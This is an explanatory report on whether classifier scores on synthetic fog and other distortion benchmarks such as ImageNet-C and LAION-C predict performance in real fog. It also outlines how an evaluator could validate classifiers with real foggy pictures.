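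- Searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related words turned up pictures resembling all four of its groups, including weather.
- Models scored much better on ImageNet-C than on a new set of artificial distortions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the new set is less familiar.
- By FID, a measure of how far apart two image collections lie in a neural network's features, ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION and the new set about 70.

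The low scores on the new set are the weakest evidence here, because a distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar. The search shows only that similar pictures exist, though Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggests that a few could be enough to improve a classifier's scores. The argument is also stronger for blur and compression than for fog, because the fog in web photographs is mostly real and looks different from ImageNet-C's synthetic fog.

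An experiment on pictorial style gives stronger evidence that web training can inflate such scores. The image-text model CLIP recognises objects unusually well in drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that such pictures made up at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION. When they trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that a filter had identified as natural photographs, it did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings. An earlier study had deleted only near-copies of the test pictures and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were drawings, paintings and the like. Similarly, even if a developer confirms that none of the test photographs were in the training data, the classifier may have trained on thousands of other foggy pictures.

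### LAION-C's artificial distortions

Li and colleagues responded by inventing six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. Fog is not one of them. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, making 131,040 images. They also grouped the original classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "chair".

They tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. They also recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. Each of the other 19 classified 600 distorted pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. A participant saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, using the best result among the models that the paper lists individually:

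| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other photographs of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
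| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and beat them easily on the others. The top model, a large network called EVA, averaged 67.5% across all six. The best human results averaged 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet 19.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling the unexpected, and have not merely seen more distortions. EVA's 47.6-point lead over ResNet-50 supports this conclusion.

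The human figures need some care because each participant apparently saw only two of the six distortions. The "best person" is therefore the best of about six people on each distortion, and the 55.2% combines results from several individuals. Stickers cover about two thirds of the object at the mildest strength and over 90% at the strongest, so a model that beats people on this distortion is probably recognising the background, as Li and colleagues suggest. This would be of limited use in a harbour, where fog hides the background first.

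A distortion can also be more familiar to some models than to others. EVA and three other networks on the list were trained partly by masked image modelling, in which a network trains on pictures with patches hidden. Those four scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on stickers, while none of the other twelve vision models listed scored above 24.6%. Li and colleagues mention this training as a possible explanation. If they are right, the sticker scores partly reflect training on similar images, which LAION-C was meant to avoid.

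Low scores could also mean that the distortions had destroyed the information needed to classify the pictures. To rule this out, Li and colleagues further trained a large network on more than 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, with increases from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. (The paper's breakdown by strength gives different averages for stickers and geometric shapes, but still shows improvement on both.) The pictures therefore still contained enough information for many more correct answers. The experiment also shows how much developers could raise a score by training on the test distortions, which they may now do by accident because LAION-C is public.

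ImageNet-C remains a fair guide to which models are better. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means the two tests rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

### Different mistakes from people's

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that models and people find the same pictures difficult. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

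$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where *pₒ* is the share of pictures on which a model and a person were both right or both wrong, and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. If a person is right on 60% of pictures and a model on 70%, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. An observed agreement of 0.66 then gives a κ of 0.26. A value of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same pictures.

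The models' values were no higher than about 0.45, so their mistakes differed considerably from people's. A harbour operator's staff therefore can't predict which foggy pictures the classifier will get wrong by looking for the ones they find hard themselves. It is hard to say how unusual this difference is. No two participants saw the same pictures, so the study couldn't measure how closely two people would have agreed.

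### When training on fog is the right remedy

Mintun and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the distortions in advance can add them to the training images. ImageNet-C forbids this for research comparisons, but a developer whose customers work in fog has good reason to train on fog. A harbour operator who needs ships identified in fog, for example, has no reason to mark a classifier down for that training.

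The operator needs to know whether training on one kind of synthetic fog also helps with other fog. A classifier trained and tested on ImageNet-C's fog may do well because it has learned the texture that program generates. No fog score can show how well a classifier will handle smoke, glare or a camera fault, however it was trained.

An evaluator can investigate both questions by adding a second fog program and a set of unfamiliar distortions. Suppose a public ResNet-50 gets 46% in ImageNet-C's fog. The evaluator adjusts the strength of an optical fog until ResNet-50 gets 46% there too, much as Mintun and colleagues matched their two sets, and then tests three products. The figures are invented:

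| Classifier | ImageNet-C fog | Optical fog | Unfamiliar distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ResNet-50 | 46% | 46% | 42% |
| Product A | 70% | 52% | 43% |
| Product B | 62% | 60% | 55% |
| Product C | 70% | 69% | 43% |

Product A leads ResNet-50 by 24 points in the first fog but only 6 in the second, which suggests that it was trained on ImageNet-C's fog or something close to it. Product C handles both fogs well but no other distortion. It is probably the best choice for a camera whose only problem is fog, while Product B is safer where conditions are unpredictable. The drop in A's lead doesn't prove how it was trained, because A might rely on backgrounds, which optical fog removes and ImageNet-C's fog doesn't. C might do well in fog because of a filter that stretches contrast.

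### Checks without the training data

The second fog should differ from the first in more than strength. Changing the size of the cloud banks, the roughness of the texture, the colour of the haze or the way it thickens with distance makes it harder for a classifier to benefit from training on one fog program. For unfamiliar distortions, an evaluator can use the ten from Mintun and colleagues or the six in LAION-C, and should report the result separately from the fog score, because a harbour camera is unlikely to produce distortions such as mosaics.

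It also helps to keep some distortions secret, because developers can train on any published test or choose the version of their model that does best on it. But testing an online service gives its provider the images, which the provider may be free to train on, so a repeat test should include some new distortions.

Holding back a few distortions is a weak check if they closely resemble the ones used in training. *BIRD* (2025), which passes robustness from one network to another, trained the first network on ImageNet-C's 15 main distortions, including fog, and tested the second on its four spare ones. Mintun and colleagues warn that these four are too similar to the main 15 for this kind of test. For example, Gaussian blur, one of the four, is already familiar to a network trained on defocus blur, one of the 15.

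The evaluator can also ask the developer for a written statement on training, which should answer these questions:

- Did the training images, including those of any model the developer started from, contain real or synthetic fog? If it was synthetic, which program made it?
- What other alterations did the developer use, including any that change contrast or overlay several pictures?
- Did the developer use scores on ImageNet-C or another public test to choose between versions?

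Many developers know only which images they used in their own part of the training. LAION is open, so a developer who starts from a model trained on it can at least search it for foggy pictures. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that outsiders have to rely on the company's own analysis of how much those images overlap with the test sets. If a product is built on CLIP, the evaluator should record the model's earlier exposure to fog as unknown, even if the developer added no foggy images.

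## Whether results on synthetic fog predict results in real fog

A classifier that performs well in two kinds of synthetic fog may still perform badly in real fog. A harbour operator who reads "60% in synthetic fog" might infer that the classifier with the best synthetic score will also be the best in real fog, that its accuracy will drop by about as much, or that it will fail on the same images. These claims need different evidence, and the first can be true when the others are false.

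| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Same ranking | Several classifiers, tested on synthetic and real foggy pictures of the same classes |
| Same accuracy gap | Also clear pictures that match the real foggy ones in everything but fog, and synthetic fog of the same density |
| Same pictures failing | Each scene photographed both clear and in real fog, with the classifier's answer to every picture |

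*FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated driving dataset, points out that real fog usually comes without a clear picture of the same view. Predictions for individual pictures are easier to find than matching clear pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *imagenet testbed*, released software that stores about a billion predictions. But their real test sets contain different photographs from their synthetic ones, so the predictions can't show whether the same pictures fail under both synthetic and real distortions.

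### Synthetic distortions and ordinary photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues used this software to run 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, including ImageNet-C's distortions and seven tests on unaltered pictures. None of the seven is about weather. One is ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in varied scenes, and four use video frames.

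"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" compared classifiers by effective robustness, which is accuracy on a new test set beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on synthetic distortions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and at about zero with effective robustness on ObjectNet, both sets of natural photographs. The paper concludes that robustness to synthetic changes often transfers little or not at all to natural ones.

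Plain accuracies can still rank classifiers similarly on the two kinds of test. For ordinary classifiers, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so a classifier with much higher clean accuracy will usually do better on both, and a fog test isn't needed to identify it.

The correlations also vary a lot between distortions:

| Synthetic distortion | ImageNetV2 | Video frames | Worst of neighbouring frames |
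|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.04 | −0.64 |

Video frames are often slightly blurred and seldom foggy, which may be why blur predicts the second column and fog doesn't. In the last column, a classifier counts as right only if it labels a frame and all its similar neighbours correctly. Networks trained to resist tiny deliberate changes did better on that test than their clean accuracy would suggest, but they can do very badly in fog. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested one such network, and the paper's supplementary results imply that it mislabelled about 97% of ImageNet-C's foggy pictures. The −0.64 probably reflects these networks, and is no reason to think that coping with fog makes a classifier worse on video.

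### Synthetic blur and real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues compared synthetic blur with real blur. They searched the photo site Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 pictures in 100 classes. They then tested ten networks on these pictures and on four of ImageNet-C's synthetic blurs. The table gives results for seven of the networks. DeepAugment, one of the training methods, alters training pictures by passing them through an image-processing network that the researchers have deliberately damaged.

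| Network | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50, about ten times more training data | 59% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 58% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 with both | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained against deliberate attacks | 74% | 71.6% |

The two columns rank the networks in nearly the same order. Over all ten, the rank correlation is about 0.94. (The published figures for ResNet-152 on the individual blurs appear to be corruption errors, but its average fits the other rows.)

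The size of the improvement carries over much less well. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger ResNet-152 lowered error by 7 points on synthetic blur and 4.4 on real blur, so a larger share of that gain carried over. Four of the networks in the table have real-blur errors between 54.2% and 54.8%, differences too small to distinguish with 1,000 pictures. The table has no clean error for the same 100 classes, so we also can't tell whether the accuracy gaps match.

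*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) concludes from this experiment that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". The experiment supports that conclusion for the ranking of classifiers under blur, but it included no real fog, snow or frost.

### How both results can hold

One network's results show why the two papers don't contradict each other. In Taori and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. It had none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Training on altered pictures seems to help when the real change affects texture and fine detail, but ImageNetV2's photographs have no particular defect of that kind.

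Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit when they trained networks to recognise types of shop from North American street pictures and tested them on French ones. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentation methods they tried helped much.

Taori and colleagues asked whether average performance across many synthetic distortions predicts robustness to natural changes in general, while the blur experiment compared one synthetic distortion with its real equivalent. Taori and colleagues say their analysis doesn't rule out a link between a particular synthetic distortion and its real equivalent. A fog test needs only that kind of link, so its value depends mostly on how closely the synthetic fog resembles real fog.

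### Photographs taken by blind people

A test set built by searching Flickr for blurry pictures may not resemble the blur that cameras produce in use. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduces VizWiz-Classification, a set of 8,900 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes. Blind people took the photographs with their phones to find out what was in front of them. Crowdworkers chose the labels, and most pictures also have a record of flaws such as blur or poor framing.

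They tested 100 classifiers and compared 90 of them on ImageNet-C as well. Their full results include these:

| Network | ImageNet-C | VizWiz, flawed pictures | VizWiz, unflawed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 48.3% | 35.9% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 56.7% | 34.1% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-C's fog | 35.4% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
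| ResNet-152 | 46.1% | 43.3% | 51.3% |

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy by 17 points on ImageNet-C, yet the network did 3 points worse than ordinary ResNet-50 on the flawed photographs. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that developers have tuned such methods too closely to synthetic distortions. That may be part of the reason, but the network also did 3 points worse on the unflawed photographs. The drop from unflawed to flawed photographs (the last two columns) is almost the same for both networks, 10.4 points against 10.6, so the special training left the network about as sensitive to real flaws as ordinary ResNet-50.

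ImageNet-C was also a poor match for these flaws. Of the 5,193 flawed pictures, 3,755 were badly framed and 1,112 were rotated, and ImageNet-C includes neither flaw. Blur, which affected 2,528 pictures, allows a fairer comparison. Across the classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on synthetic blur was associated with 0.42 extra points on the blurred photographs. In the Flickr experiment, the 20-point improvement shrank to 7 points, a ratio of 0.35. Nobody has shown that fog behaves like blur, but if it does, a ten-point lead on synthetic fog would correspond to a lead of about four points in real fog.

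### Distortions that follow the shape of the scene

One way to improve the match is to make the distortions more realistic. Kar and colleagues built 20 distortions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. For defocus blur, their program cuts the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to its distance from the plane in focus, and recombines them. For camera movement, it turns the photograph into a cloud of points, moves a virtual camera through the cloud and combines the views, so that near objects smear more than distant ones. ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture equally in both cases. Kar and colleagues' fog uses the optical formula.

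Each distortion with a counterpart in ImageNet-C has five strengths, chosen so that its average SSIM, the measure of image similarity used earlier, matches its counterpart's. This makes it less likely that differences in results come from one set of distortions being stronger than the other.

Labelled real pictures of each distortion would have been expensive, so Kar and colleagues checked realism against Adobe After Effects, a professional visual-effects program. They made 200 pictures with the focus on near or far objects, using both their own program and After Effects, and gave them to a network that estimates which way each surface in a room faces. The network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. The correlation with After Effects was clearly lower for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. The check compares errors picture by picture, so it is rare evidence that a network fails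 on the same pictures in both versions. But the After Effects pictures were also synthetic, and the check did not include fog.

They also tested whether estimated distances are good enough. Using 1,280 distorted pictures of rooms with known distances, they compared the network's errors when the program used the true distances with its errors when the program used MiDaS's estimates. The correlation was 0.79, which supports applying the method to ordinary photographs.

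Training on flat distortions left some weaknesses in place. These are the errors of a larger network on the same surface task (lower is better):

| Training | Flat distortions | Depth-based distortions | After Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mixed dataset | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 |
| Flat distortions added | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 |
| Depth-based distortions added too | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 |

Adding flat distortions to the training cut the error on flat distortions by 10% but on depth-based ones by only 3%. Adding depth-based distortions as well cut the After Effects error by another 24%, although the training then included the same kind of focus blur as the test. The error on ordinary photographs barely changed.

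Kar and colleagues also applied their depth-based distortions to ImageNet and tested classifiers on the result. The classifiers ranked in a similar order to that on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. ANT, which trains a network on noise, beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only equalled it on the depth-based set. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much more on ImageNet-C than on the depth-based set. That combination also lost much or all of its advantage on real blur and on blind people's photographs, so a large lead on ImageNet-C alone may not carry over to other images.

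### Evidence from real fog

The most direct evidence comes from segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of a picture. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares segmentation models on ImageNet-C's distortions and on ACDC, a collection of street scenes in real fog, snow and other difficult conditions. The score is mean intersection over union: for each class, the area where the model's answer and the true label overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over classes. These are the correlations between models' synthetic and real scores:

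| Synthetic distortion | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |
| Average of all | All of ACDC | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that synthetic fog scores account for only about 12% of the variation in real fog scores. Synthetic frost scores predicted performance in real fog considerably better than synthetic fog scores did. There is no obvious optical reason for this. It might be partly chance, or frost scores might track a model's general quality more closely. Either way, the result weakens the case for choosing a classifier by its ImageNet-C fog score alone. Averaging scores over several distortions may be a safer way to rank classifiers, even for someone who cares only about fog.

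The study tested ImageNet-C's flat fog, so its result may not apply to optical fog. Becker and colleagues note that benchmark makers designed their fog to stress models, while physical simulations aim to approximate the atmosphere. Optical fog would plausibly predict real fog better, but that still needs testing.

Recent work with optical fog has mostly concerned training. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) examines how the amount and density of synthetic fog in training affect detectors, which locate objects in a picture, and whether such training is a useful start before adapting to real fog. Even if synthetic fog is good training material, it could still give misleading test scores. *FogDrive* provides each simulated scene in clear weather and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. When programs removed the fog before detection, the image similarity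 measures PSNR and SSIM failed to predict how well the detectors then performed, which is a reason to be cautious about using image similarity to judge realism.

No published study seems to directly compare ordinary image classifiers in synthetic and real fog. The best-known collections of real fog images, such as ACDC and Foggy Zurich, consist of street scenes for segmentation. In a fog chamber, researchers can photograph the same objects with and without fog, which would help them test whether a classifier fails on the same pictures in synthetic fog as in real fog.

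Some of the segmentation evidence should carry over to classifiers, because segmentation models often contain the same networks and fog reduces contrast for both. But a segmentation score includes distant buildings and cars, which real fog hides first, while a classifier often has to label one large object close to the camera. The error from testing with flat fog may therefore differ between the two tasks. The 0.35 is a good reason to doubt a ranking of classifiers based on synthetic fog, but it doesn't estimate how well that ranking would hold in real fog.

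### A small validation with real fog

An evaluator can fill this gap for one site. For the roadside camera, the steps are:

1. Collect pictures of vehicles on foggy days, one per vehicle, and record the visibility each time.
2. Get the labels from something the fog doesn't affect, such as a second camera close to the road. People labelling the foggy pictures by eye would discard vehicles they couldn't identify, and the classifier would look better than it is.
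3. Collect clear pictures from the same season and hours, with a similar mix of vehicles and distances.
4. Add optical fog to the clear pictures, with the same spread of visibilities as on the real foggy days.
5. Run the products under consideration, and several public classifiers, on all three sets.

Suppose a product classifies 90% of pictures correctly in clear conditions, 74% in synthetic fog and 66% in real fog. Accuracy falls by 16 points in synthetic fog and 24 in real fog, so the synthetic test understates the loss by 8 points. With 5,000 clear pictures and 400 real foggy ones, the margin of error on that difference is about ±4.8 points, so it is probably not due to chance. Adding sensor noise or drops on the lens to the synthetic pictures may reduce the difference. If the evaluator adjusts the fog program this way, they should confirm the improvement on new pictures of real fog.

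The number of real foggy pictures limits what the comparison can detect:

| Real foggy pictures | Margin on the difference between the gaps | Difference between two classifiers that the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.7 points | 10 points |
| 400 | ±5.0 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.3 points | 3 points |

The margins assume 5,000 clear pictures and an accuracy near 60%. The last column assumes that, on 15% of the pictures, exactly one of the two classifiers is right. "Usually" means four times in five. About 400 pictures are enough for a first check, but 100 will reveal only a large failure.

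These numbers treat every picture as independent, but pictures from one foggy morning share the same light and the same fog. If *m* pictures come from each morning and their results have a correlation of ρ, then *n* pictures are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a within-morning correlation of ρ = 0.05, 400 pictures from ten mornings give about as much information as 136 independent ones, while 400 from 40 mornings give about as much as 276. It is therefore better to spread the collection over a whole winter.

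To compare rankings, the evaluator should choose public classifiers whose clean accuracies are close to those of the products. Including a much weaker classifier such as AlexNet would raise the correlation between synthetic and real scores without showing that the test can separate good products. Even ten classifiers give only a rough estimate, since a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. A buyer with three products can skip the correlation and check whether the product that scores best in synthetic fog also scores best in real fog.

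To test whether synthetic and real fog make the classifier fail on the same subjects, the evaluator can use moored ships or parked lorries, because a moving lorry rarely passes the camera in both fog and clear weather. The evaluator photographs each one on a clear day and on a foggy day, adds synthetic fog to the clear picture, and calculates the error consistency between the classifier's results on the synthetic and real fog pictures. Comparing two real foggy days of equal visibility in the same way gives a realistic upper limit, since even real fog won't produce exactly the same failures twice.
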